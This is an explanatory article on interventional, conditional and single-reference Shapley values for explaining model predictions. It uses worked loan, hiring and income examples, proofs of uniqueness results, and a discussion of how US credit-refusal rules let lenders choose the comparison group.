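# Interventional, conditional and single-reference Shapley values for explaining model predictions

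## What does a Shapley explanation compare a prediction with?

A Shapley explanation splits one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input features, such as an applicant's income or a patient's blood pressure. Each feature's share is called its attribution. The rule for the split comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who work together might divide the proceeds. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, and researchers began to apply it to individual predictions around 2009. Most users now encounter it as SHAP, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls Shapley values a default tool for feature attribution.

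The Shapley rule takes as input one number for each set of features, but a model does not come with these numbers. Whoever wants the explanation has to produce them by choosing what to compare the prediction with and what to feed the model in place of a missing feature.

### A refused loan

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model on data from the lending platform Lending Club to predict from five features whether a borrower would default. One applicant with a high income got a score of 0.28, too risky for a lender that accepts 15 percent of applications. Why did the model give this applicant a score of 0.28?

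The applicant's score was 0.28, and the average over all applications was 0.14. Compared with that average, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 and the address 0.03, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed 0.00 each. Merrick and Taly then compared the score with the accepted applications only, whose average was 0.05. Recent accounts now contributed 0.11, the address 0.04, the debt-to-income ratio 0.03, and credit score and income 0.02 each. An applicant who saw only the first set of figures would conclude that her credit score and her debts had no bearing on the refusal. Both sets are correct, but they divide up different gaps because the explanation depends on what the score is compared with. The first set divides up the 0.14 between her score and the average for all applications, and the second divides up the 0.23 between her score and the average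 for accepted applications.

People also seem to explain events by comparison. Miller, who credits the idea to Lipton, found in a review of the social sciences that an explanation accounts for an event relative to another event that did not occur, as in "Why P rather than Q?" *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) applies this finding to Shapley values. The right Q depends on who is asking. In Merrick and Taly's example, grading software awards a B+, and the useful comparison is with the submissions that got an A-, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions.

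### From a value function to attributions

The two ends of the gap are not enough to divide it. To credit income with its share, one needs to know what the model would predict from the income alone, from the income and the credit score without the debts, and so on through every combination. A value function v supplies these numbers: v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. At one end stands v(none), the comparison; at the other stands v(all), the prediction itself. (Many authors subtract v(none) from every entry so that the list starts at zero. The attributions stay the same, since they depend only on differences.)

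With two features there are two orders in which to reveal them. If feature 1 comes first, it moves the output from v(none) to v(1). If it comes second, it moves the output from v(2) to v(1,2). Its Shapley value is the average of the two moves:

attribution of feature 1 = ½ × ( [v(1) − v(none)] + [v(1,2) − v(2)] )

Feature 2 gets the mirror image, and the two attributions add up to v(1,2) − v(none), the whole gap. With d features there are d! orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and the same average becomes

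attribution of feature i = sum, over all sets S without i, of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange those that come before it and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after. The cost is plain from the formula, since the number of sets doubles with each new feature and passes a million at twenty. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about that number. Beyond it, one can draw orders at random and average over those.

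Shapley proved that this average is the only rule that meets a short set of conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to v(all) − v(none). Symmetry requires two features that add the same amount to every set to get the same attribution. Linearity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Finally, a feature that adds nothing to any set must get nothing. Textbooks usually list these as four axioms, but the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original three, in which a wider form of efficiency also covers the feature that adds nothing.

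Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof. They start with a value function that equals 1 when every feature in some group is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group add nothing, so their attributions are 0. Features inside it are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. Any value function that is 0 when no features are present is a weighted sum of such functions, so linearity fixes its attributions.

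All of these conditions apply to v, not to the model, f. Turning f into v is a separate choice that the theorem does not cover. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call this step non-trivial in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argue that the uniqueness result loses its meaning because people take this step in several ways and get very different attributions. Uniqueness holds for each value function separately, so it cannot help anyone choose between two of them. A condition that v meets also need not hold for f. For example, with one common choice of v, a feature that the model never uses can still receive credit.

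### Three value functions

Here x is the input to explain, x_S is its values on the known features, and the "rest" is the features left out. Most papers use one of three ways to fill in the rest.

The single-reference value function takes one specific input b, the reference point, and lets its values stand in for the missing ones:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

For the loan, b might be one accepted applicant, or an applicant with average values throughout.

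The interventional value function keeps the known features fixed, takes the rest from each member of a set of background data in turn, whether or not they fit the known ones, and averages the model's outputs (E stands for the average, X for a random member of the data):

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The applicant keeps her income and borrows everyone else's debts, one person at a time.

The conditional value function averages only over data that agree with what is known:

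v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here the debts come from people with her income.

Merrick and Taly give a model small enough to work through by hand. A moving company's system scores an applicant 1 if the applicant is male and lifts well, and 0 otherwise. In the data, 50 percent of applicants are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who do not, and 10 percent are women who do not. No woman lifts well. The prediction to explain is the score of 1 for a man who lifts well. The single-reference row below uses a woman who does not lift well as the reference point.

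| Value function | v(none) | v(male) | v(lifter) | v(both) | Attribution of "male" | Attribution of "lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

Merrick and Taly report the interventional and conditional attributions; the other entries follow from the formulas. For v(lifter), the interventional version fixes "good lifter" and draws the sex from all applicants, 90 percent of whom are men, so the average score is 0.9. That average includes women who lift well, although there are none in the data. The conditional version averages over only the good lifters in the data, who are all men, so the average score is 1. The difference is smaller for v(male), because half of all applicants lift well, compared with five in nine of the men.

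Interventional and conditional attributions computed from the same data have the same baseline, because both formulas reduce to the average prediction when no feature is known. They therefore split the same total, and the formulas differ only when some but not all features are known. If the features are statistically independent, the two methods give the same attributions. Using a single reference point changes the total as well, here from 0.5 to 1. Another family, the causal value functions, lets the remaining features respond to the known ones according to a causal graph.

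### Rival names

These value functions go by several names. The interventional function is also called "marginal", because it draws the left-out features from their marginal distribution, ignoring the known features. The conditional function is also called "observational". Chen and colleagues use "observational" and "interventional", and write the second with the do-operator from causal theory, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], which means that someone sets the known features to x_S. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses both the background average and the do-operator to write the same quantity. The intervention changes only an entry in the model's input, such as income, and not the person's actual income.

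*Null importance* (2026), published within about a month of that work, uses "interventional" differently, to mean causal Shapley values, and calls conditional ones "observational/statistical". *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) calls conditional values "on-manifold" and interventional values "off-manifold", where the manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. It also describes the off-manifold version as a simplification of the on-manifold one that assumes independent features. Other researchers disagree and regard the interventional version as the correct one in its own right.

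Sundararajan and Najmi use the names Baseline Shapley, Random Baseline Shapley and Conditional Expectations Shapley, in the order of the table above. The meaning of "baseline" also varies between papers. Sundararajan and Najmi use it for an input, the reference point b, while *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* uses it for the number v(none).

### From Shapley to SHAP

Statisticians were already using the Shapley value to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables, retraining the regression on every subset, when Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied it to a single prediction in 2009. They also retrained the model for each subset. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) instead kept the one trained classifier and averaged its output over every combination of values that the left-out features could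 take, weighting each combination equally.

Their example is the expression "1 OR 1". Existing methods hid one value at a time. Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so they gave neither value any credit. Using all subsets fixes this because it includes the case where both values are hidden. Three of the four possible combinations then give 1, so v(none) is ¾. If either value is known, v is 1. The formula therefore gives each value ½ × (¼ + 0), or ⅛.

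The moving company example comes from *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016), which had the different aim of finding out whether a decision system discriminates. Sex and lifting ability are correlated in the data, and it matters legally which of them the system uses. In the paper's illustration, an analyst replaces the sex of every female applicant with a random value and sees no change in how many women the system approves. When he randomizes their lifting ability instead, approvals of women rise by 20 percent. Random replacement is meant to break the correlation between the two inputs. The paper uses the Shapley value as one way to average an input's influence over the sets of inputs it might belong to.

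These choices lead to different attributions. For the man in the table above, Merrick and Taly calculate 0.375 for each feature using Štrumbelj and Kononenko's equal weighting. Datta and colleagues' scheme, which draws each left-out feature separately, gives 0.075 for "male" and 0.475 for "lifter".

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought six existing methods under one description and introduced the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. A forerunner of their work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), presents the approach as an extension of Štrumbelj's. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, the third of the formulas above. But that expectation is hard to compute, so they replace it in two steps:

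E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] ≈ E[f(x_S, X_rest)] ≈ f(x_S, E[X_rest])

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" defines the value function as the conditional one and approximates it in two steps. The first step, labelled "assume feature independence", gives the interventional value function. The second, labelled "assume model linearity", approximates the interventional function with a single reference point, the average input. The paper calls both assumptions optional.

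If the features are independent, the first step introduces no error. If they are not, the interventional value differs from the conditional one, and more background data only makes the estimate of the interventional value more precise. Kernel SHAP, the method in the same work that estimates attributions for any model by a weighted regression, relied on the independence assumption in practice. People who ran it on correlated data therefore got interventional attributions, even though the definition they had read was conditional. Merrick and Taly accordingly list "SHAP" and "KernelSHAP" as two methods with different results.

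The name SHAP has since come to be used more often for the approximation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common one and cites Lundberg and Lee for it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes SHAP values as interventional. Both descriptions differ from the 2017 definition but fit current practice, since recent releases of the widely used software default to the interventional version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*.

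Researchers could resolve the mismatch between the conditional definition and its approximation by changing either one. Aas and colleagues kept the definition and built estimators that account for the dependence between features. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was itself the right quantity, because it measures what the model does when someone changes its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi also criticized the conditional version, and proposed using a single reference point instead.

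## What changes when the comparison is with one reference point instead of an average over the data?

The single-reference method, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, needs no data beyond the reference point b. A toy credit score shows how it behaves. Suppose a lender multiplies an applicant's income by the length of her credit history, each in some convenient unit:

f = income × history

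The applicant has an income of 2 and a history of 1, so she scores 2. The reference point is a man with an income of 4 and a history of 3, who scores 12. Her income with his history would score 6, and his income with her history would score 4. These are v(income) and v(history), and the two-feature formula gives

attribution of income = ½ × ( [6 − 12] + [2 − 4] ) = −4

attribution of history = ½ × ( [4 − 12] + [2 − 6] ) = −6

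The attributions add up to −10, which is f(x) − f(b), the distance between her score and his.

If we now compare her with a woman who has the same income of 2, a history of 5 and a score of 10, swapping their incomes changes nothing, so income gets 0 and history gets the whole difference of −8. In any model, if x and b have the same value for a feature, the model receives the same input whether that feature counts as known or missing, so every term in the Shapley formula for that feature is 0. A feature the model doesn't use also gets 0, whatever the reference point. A reader who doesn't see the reference point therefore can't tell whether income got 0 because the model ignores it or because the two people earn the same.

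### The uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi restated Shapley's conditions on v as conditions on the model. A feature the model doesn't use must get an attribution of 0. If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions must be the sums of theirs. If swapping the values of two features never changes f's output, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in b, they must get equal attributions. The attributions must add up to f(x) − f(b).

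Baseline Shapley meets these four conditions, but so do infinitely many other methods, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes on a straight line from b to x. This is because a player in a cooperative game is either in or out, while an income can lie anywhere between the reference person's and the applicant's, and methods can differ in how they credit the steps in between. Sundararajan and Najmi needed two more conditions to single out one method.

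Affine scale invariance requires that attributions not depend on a feature's unit or zero point, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Demand monotonicity requires that if f never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature in x, with everything else fixed, does not lower its attribution. In the toy score, if the applicant's income rises from 2 to 3 while the reference point stays at (2,5), the attribution of income rises from 0 to 3.

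The theorem is that Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets all of these conditions, apart from some technical ones. The published corollary omits the condition on the total, apparently because Sundararajan and Najmi see it as part of framing the problem. The condition is needed because a method that halved every Baseline Shapley attribution would meet all the others.

The proof borrows a result from economics. Friedman and Moulin studied in 1999 how people who demand different amounts of a service should share its cost, and they showed that only one method, Shapley–Shubik, meets the corresponding conditions. Their setting assumes that nobody demands a negative amount and that the cost never falls as demand rises. A model and a reference point do not usually look like that, so Sundararajan and Najmi convert them in two steps:

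1. They shift each feature so that the reference value becomes 0, and flip the sign of any feature whose value in x is below the reference. Affine scale invariance guarantees that the attributions stay the same.
2. The output may still fall as some feature rises. They add a linear function steep enough to cancel every fall. By linearity, the attributions for f are those for the sum minus those for the linear function.

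Both the sum and the linear function are now cost-sharing problems, and each has only one solution.

The second step of the proof works only if the model's slopes are bounded. A decision tree doesn't meet this condition because its output jumps. One can still compute Baseline Shapley for the tree models that many lenders use, but the proof doesn't show that it is the only suitable method for them.

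More importantly, the theorem only compares methods that use the same reference point b. It does not show how to choose b or that one reference point is better than many. Averaging over many reference points still preserves most of the properties, including linearity, demand monotonicity and the assignment of 0 to unused features.

Symmetry is less straightforward. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 1 or 2, and we want to explain the input (2,2). If 90 percent of the data have a 2 in the first feature and 50 percent have a 2 in the second, the interventional attributions are 0.1 and 0.5, although the model treats the features alike. Merrick and Taly regard such differences as artifacts of the data. In their moving company example, being a man gets very little credit because 90 percent of applicants are men. But a single reference point of (1,2) also gives unequal attributions, 1 and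 0. Baseline Shapley still satisfies the symmetry condition, because the condition applies only when the two features have equal values in the reference point. Sundararajan and Najmi note that the average also satisfies it if the data are symmetric in the two features. The two methods differ less on symmetry than the theorem suggests, and a person who asks for a comparison with the population may well want to know that a value is common there.

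### An average of single comparisons

For any set S, the interventional value function is the mean of the single-reference value functions, one for each member b of the background data. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts entries of v with fixed weights, so it makes no difference whether one averages before applying it or after:

interventional attribution of feature i = mean, over all b in the background data, of the attribution of i relative to b

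Merrick and Taly proved this in 2019. The table shows a check of their result on the toy score, with the man and the woman from above as the only background data. The last row uses a single reference point halfway between them.

| Comparison | v(none) | v(income) | v(history) | v(both) | Attribution of income | Attribution of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (4,3) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −4 | −6 |
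| Reference (2,5) | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −8 |
| Interventional, both people | 11 | 8 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −7 |
| Reference (3,4), their average | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | −2.5 | −7.5 |

The interventional attributions, −2 and −7, are the means of the two rows above them. Comparing the applicant with the average person instead gives −2.5 and −7.5. The two bottom rows differ only in v(none). The average of the two scores is 11, but a person with average income and average history scores 12, because the product of two averages is not generally the average of the products. The extra point widens the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline, and Shapley values split it equally between the two features.

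For a linear model, using the mean of the data as the single reference point gives the same attributions as averaging over the data. If the score were 3 × income + 2 × history, the attribution of income would be 3 times the difference in income from the reference point, and averaging those differences over the data gives the difference from the average income. Lundberg and Lee's second approximation step, which replaces the background data with its mean, is therefore exact for linear models but can be inaccurate for others.

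Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) proved the averaging identity in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* and changed DeepSHAP, a fast method that approximates Shapley values in neural networks, to match it. The 2017 version compared each input with the average input. The new version compares each input with every member of the background data separately and then takes the mean of the results. Chen et al. call this the correct approach, which it is if the target is the interventional value. They also extended the method to chains of models, such as a bank's model that takes in a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. Each company can explain its own part without showing its model to the others, as long as all of them use the same reference applicants.

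The identity does not extend to conditional values. Chen and colleagues credit Merrick and Taly with a matching result for conditional values, but Merrick and Taly proved theirs for the interventional average and pointed out that the conditional value function does not fit. They argue that a feature the model does not use gets 0 relative to every reference point, so it gets 0 in every average of such comparisons. Conditional values can give that feature credit, so they cannot be an average of this kind.

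### What the mean can hide

An interventional attribution is a mean over comparisons with individual reference points, and those comparisons can vary widely. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals and explained a prediction of 210. Relative to the whole data set, temperature contributed 47 rentals and the hour of the day only 3. But in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value. It raised the prediction a lot relative to some reference hours and lowered it a lot relative to others, so these effects nearly cancelled in the mean.

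The spread also shows how far to trust an estimate from a sample. For N reference points, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the attributions) / √N

With 100 randomly chosen reference points, Merrick and Taly got attributions of −10 for the hour and 8 for whether it was a working day. The intervals ran from −36 to 15 and from −1 to 12, so the sign of both attributions was uncertain. With the full test set, the intervals narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day. A sample of 100 was not unusually small, because the official Kernel SHAP software at the time warned users who supplied more reference points than that.

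Merrick and Taly also replaced the single mean with several. They used a model that estimates whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and examined a well-educated person with a surprisingly low score. Relative to everyone, education contributed −0.01, which suggests that it hardly mattered. They then grouped the reference people by the attributions that comparison with each one produced. Education raised the person's score by 0.08 relative to one group (28 percent of the data) and lowered it by 0.47 relative to another (2 percent). A third group, 55 percent of the data, consisted of people much like the one being explained, so more than half of the comparisons in the overall average gave every feature an attribution near 0.

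### Whole people or shuffled columns

The same table of data can supply different reference points to average over, depending on how they are sampled. Sampling whole rows makes each reference point a real case. Sampling each feature separately from its own column removes the dependence between features and creates cases that may not be in the table.

Sundararajan and Najmi give a minimal example. The model multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂, and the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), half of each. The input to explain is (1,1). Whole rows score 1 half of the time, so v(none) is 0.5. Shuffling the columns makes all four combinations equally likely, and only one of them scores 1, so v(none) drops to 0.25. If one feature is known, v is 0.5 either way, because a single missing feature has no other missing feature to be linked with. The attributions are

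whole rows: ½ × ( [0.5 − 0.5] + [1 − 0.5] ) = 0.25 for each feature

shuffled columns: ½ × ( [0.5 − 0.25] + [1 − 0.5] ) = 0.375 for each feature

The totals also differ, 0.5 against 0.75. In the moving company example, Datta and colleagues' attributions differ from the interventional ones because of shuffling, which lowers v(none) from 0.5 to 0.45 and so adds 0.025 to each feature's attribution. Merrick and Taly saw the same effect in the bike model, where the attributions added up to 60 rentals with whole rows and 69 with shuffled columns.

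Whole rows have the advantage that v(none) is the average prediction for real cases. With shuffled columns, the explanation measures the distance from the average prediction for an invented population. In the example, that average is 0.25, although half of the real cases score 1.

A scheme that ignores the data can produce even more misleading attributions. When Merrick and Taly gave every possible value equal weight in the income model, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 and the other features received almost nothing. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90 percent of the people in the data. But a value drawn uniformly from the whole range is almost never exactly 0, so nearly every reference point had capital gains.

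### Choosing the comparison on purpose

Because every set of background data amounts to a list of comparisons, we can choose the list to fit the question. Merrick and Taly did this when they compared their rejected borrower with accepted applications only. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on a US health survey to predict whether a person will die within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man in two ways. His age and sex mattered most when they compared him with everyone in the survey. When they compared him with other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more, because being active is less common among men his age.

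To choose such groups automatically, Chen and colleagues sorted the people in the survey into eight clusters by age and sex and compared each person with the nearest cluster. They recommend clustering on meaningful features that nobody can change. In a test on older men, they replaced the features that the explanation ranked highest with the average values for older men and recorded how far the prediction moved. Explanations relative to older men did substantially better than those relative to everyone, which is to be expected because the test itself used older men's averages. The result confirms that the method explains predictions relative to older men, but it cannot show that older men are the better comparison group.

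Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a similar approach for refused loans. They propose a reference point that matches the applicant on everything she cannot change, such as her age, but can differ on things she can, such as whether she has a high school diploma. The features that match get exactly 0, and the whole difference between her prediction and the reference point's is divided among features she might be able to change. They acknowledge that somebody has to find such a reference point and keep it in mind when reading the result, and they recommend averaging over many points when no single one stands out.

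Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, argued that even "accepted applicants" is too broad a group. It includes home-owners with decades-old accounts, and a young applicant with no mortgage learns little from being compared with them. The group is also the same for every applicant. Their method instead builds a separate group for each applicant from counterfactuals, which are similar cases that got the opposite decision.

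Their procedure first replaces each feature value with its rank in the training data, so that differences in income and account age are on the same scale. It then finds the 100 nearest cases with the opposite decision, measuring distance as the sum of the differences in rank. These cases become the background data for an ordinary interventional calculation. Finally, it compares the applicant's value for each feature with the average among the 100 and reports whether she would have to raise or lower it. A Shapley value does not give this direction, because a feature can count heavily against two applicants even though one should raise it and the other should lower it.

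To test the idea, Albini and his co-authors simulated applicants who follow the advice. Each applicant changed only the features that counted most against her, in the direction the explanation gave, until the model reversed its decision. The researchers measured how far she had to move in rank. They used up to 4,000 rejected cases from each of three data sets, two on lending and one on wine quality. They compared explanations based on counterfactuals with explanations relative to the whole training set, to cases with the opposite label and to cases with the opposite prediction. On all three data sets, following the counterfactual explanations more often than not reversed the decision with a smaller move. This advantage tended to grow when the applicant could change more features. The simulated applicants also ended up closer to real cases, in regions where the data were denser.

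Some of the gain, however, may come from better directions rather than better attributions. The new method gave each applicant her own directions, while the other explanations had to use one direction per feature for everybody, based on that feature's correlation with the outcome. Albini and colleagues also defined the measure themselves and did not involve actual applicants. They write that they do not claim to have solved the problem of predicting how people respond to explanations.

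When all applicants share one background, their attributions start from the same v(none), so we can compare two applicants' attributions to examine why one scored lower than the other. A background that changes from person to person makes this comparison harder, because each set of attributions then divides up a different gap between the applicant's score and v(none).

### Can the chooser steer the result?

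Someone who can choose the reference point to suit the question can also choose it to get the answer they prefer. Suppose that the toy lender approves scores of 5 or more, so it refuses the applicant at (2,1) and approves the man at (4,3), the woman at (2,5) and a third person with an income of 1 and a history of 5. Relative to these three people, the attribution of the applicant's income is −4, 0 and +3. All three explanations are correct, and all three use an approved applicant as the reference. A lender that preferred not to discuss income could therefore choose the woman, and one that wanted to praise the applicant's income could choose the third person.

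Choosing a reference point that matches a person's unchangeable features can also hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly include a variant of the moving company's system that hires every man and no woman. Comparing a rejected woman with a man gives her sex an attribution of −1 and her lifting ability 0. Comparing her with other women makes every attribution 0, because the system rejects them too. The matched reference point is the most useful for advice because it leaves out what she cannot change, but this also makes it the worst for detecting discrimination.

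Choosing a different reference point can reduce a feature's attribution to 0 or change its sign, but a feature the model does not use gets 0 relative to every reference point. The attributions must also add up to the difference between two actual outputs of the model, one for the input being explained and one for the reference point.

Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity to the baseline among the common failures of attribution methods. They recommend that anyone who publishes an attribution also report the reference, because no attribution is free of assumptions. If the lender had to state that it compared the applicant with someone on the same income, she could see why income received an attribution of zero. But disclosure helps only readers who understand the comparison. Albini and colleagues point out that "the training set" means little to a customer who has never seen it, and think she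 can more easily relate to a group of similar customers.

Merrick and Taly would have the person who receives the explanation choose the references. This prevents the lender from steering the explanation, at least when that person knows what to ask for. A fixed rule, such as using the nearest counterfactuals, also prevents this, but someone still has to set the rule. In Albini and colleagues' experiments, the best number of neighbours varied between 10 and 100 depending on the data set, and a lender could try several settings before choosing one.

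Averaging over all the data is only a partial solution. The lender can no longer choose a single convenient person for the comparison, but the result still depends on who is in the data. If nearly all of a lender's past applicants had short credit histories, a short history will get little blame, however heavily the model penalizes it. The strongest protection may be to show the individual comparisons, or at least Merrick and Taly's groups, along with the mean. A lender that had to show the applicant −4, 0 and +3 together could not present any one of them as the full explanation.

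### What US lenders may compare with

US law already deals with this choice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. In August 2026, its *Comment for 1002.9* did not require any one method for selecting the reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system, but it described two acceptable methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one.

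For a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up, these two methods compute interventional Shapley values. Revealing a factor changes the total by the applicant's points minus the average points for that factor. This change is the same whatever order the factors are revealed in, so it is the factor's Shapley value, and it is also the shortfall specified in the commentary. The two methods differ only in the background data.

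Different reference points can still produce different main reasons for the same applicant's score. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. Applicants near the passing score average 35 and 50, so she falls 15 points short on income and 20 on credit history, which makes credit history the main reason. All applicants together average 38 and 42, so she falls 18 points short on income and 12 on credit history, which makes income the main reason. The lender may use either comparison.

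The group near the passing score is narrower than Merrick and Taly's accepted applications, which include even the safest borrowers. It is closer to Albini and colleagues' counterfactuals, since both compare the applicant with people who only just succeeded or who resemble her. But the commentary selects people by their total score, and two applicants can reach the same total in very different ways.

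Other parts of the commentary restrict the lender's freedom by requiring the reasons to describe factors that the system actually scored and to include every factor that was a principal reason. A lender could easily break the second rule by using a reference point that matches the applicant on a heavily weighted factor, because that factor would receive a value of 0 and drop off the list. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is also unlikely to help. An applicant may therefore receive a short list that doesn't show the size or direction of each factor's effect or mention whom the lender compared her with.

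In an April 2024 circular on artificial intelligence and complex credit models, the CFPB told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons did not specifically and accurately describe why they had refused the applicant. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) opposed amendments to Regulation B proposed on 13 November of that year, arguing that they would unfairly exclude many people from credit. The passage on choosing a comparison was still in the commentary nine months after the proposal.

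The commentary's two methods assume that each factor has its own score. In a model that multiplies income by history, as in the toy example, neither factor has one. A lender with such a model could use interventional Shapley values with one of the two approved groups as background data. For an additive model, this would reduce to the approved method. It is hard to say whether the reasons it finds for other models count as "substantially similar", because the standard refers to factor scores that those models do not produce.

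## How do interventional and conditional values divide credit between correlated features?

When features are correlated, the known ones carry information about the missing ones. The conditional value function uses this information, but the interventional one does not, so the two methods can divide the same total differently.

Independent features carry no such information, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the interventional and conditional v(S) are then equal. The interventional v(S) fixes the features in S at x_S and averages the model's output over the remaining values of every member of the background data. The conditional v(S) averages only over the members who match x on S. If the features are independent, the remaining values have the same distribution among those members as among everyone, so the two averages are the same.

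### The linear case

A linear model shows exactly what correlation does. Let

f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d

In the interventional value function, a known feature contributes β_i x_i to the average output and a missing one contributes β_i μ_i, where μ_i is the feature's mean. Revealing feature i changes v by the same amount whichever features are already known, so

interventional attribution of feature i = β_i (x_i − μ_i)

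This holds no matter how strongly the features are correlated. Conditional attributions have the same form when the features are independent. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) points out that when the features are independent and normally distributed, each attribution depends only on how far the feature lies from its own mean.

Now take two features that both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be ρ. Someone who knows x₁ expects the other feature to be ρx₁, and someone who knows x₂ expects the first to be ρx₂. With β₀ = 0, the conditional value function is

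v(none) = 0

v(1) = β₁x₁ + β₂ρx₁

v(2) = β₂x₂ + β₁ρx₂

v(1,2) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

and the two-feature Shapley formula gives

attribution of feature 1 = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

attribution of feature 2 = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

The term before the plus sign is the interventional attribution. The term after it differs only in sign between the two lines, so correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. Feature 1 gains ½ρβ₂x₁ because it predicts part of feature 2's contribution, and it loses ½ρβ₁x₂ because feature 2 predicts part of feature 1's contribution. If these amounts are equal, both methods give the same attributions. This happens at any correlation when the two features have the same coefficient and the same value.

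The methods differ most visibly when the model uses only one of the features. Suppose a lender's score is the applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so that β = (1, 0). The data also include years of schooling, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income. The table shows how the methods explain the scores of two applicants who both have an income of 1. One has more schooling than average and the other has less.

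| Input (income, schooling) | v(none) | v(income) | v(schooling) | v(both) | Interventional attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.4 and −0.4 |

Both applicants score 1, and changing their schooling would not affect either score. But the conditional method gives schooling a positive value for one applicant and a negative value for the other. Someone who knew only that the second applicant had little schooling would expect a score of −0.8. Learning the applicant's income would then raise the expected score by 1.8. If they learned the income first, the expected score would rise by 1, and learning the schooling afterwards would not change it. Income's conditional value is the average of these two increases, 1.4.

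The model contains no interaction between income and schooling, but the conditional value function does. For the first applicant, income alone is worth 1 and schooling alone is worth 0.8, but together they are worth only 1. The overlap is 0.8, and the Shapley formula subtracts half of it from each feature's value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls this kind of interaction redundancy and distinguishes it from synergy, in which features are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The Shapley value splits both kinds equally among the features involved.

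In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues simulated a model with three features, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, and explained the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, both methods give 1, 2 and 3. If only the last two features are correlated, the formula above gives conditional attributions of 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so the last two both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

For any number of normally distributed features, the expected values of the missing ones are

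E[X_rest | X_S = x_S] = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where Σ holds the variances and covariances. Since this is linear in x, the conditional attributions of a linear model are linear in x as well. Chen and colleagues use this to do the expensive part of the calculation, which runs over all sets of features, once for the whole data set. Each further explanation then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

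### Why this breaks no Shapley axiom

Conditional values give schooling credit although the lender's score does not contain it. They break no Shapley axiom, because the axioms apply to the value function v, and schooling moves v from 0 to 0.8 when it is the first feature known. They fail only the versions of the axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi restated for the model f.

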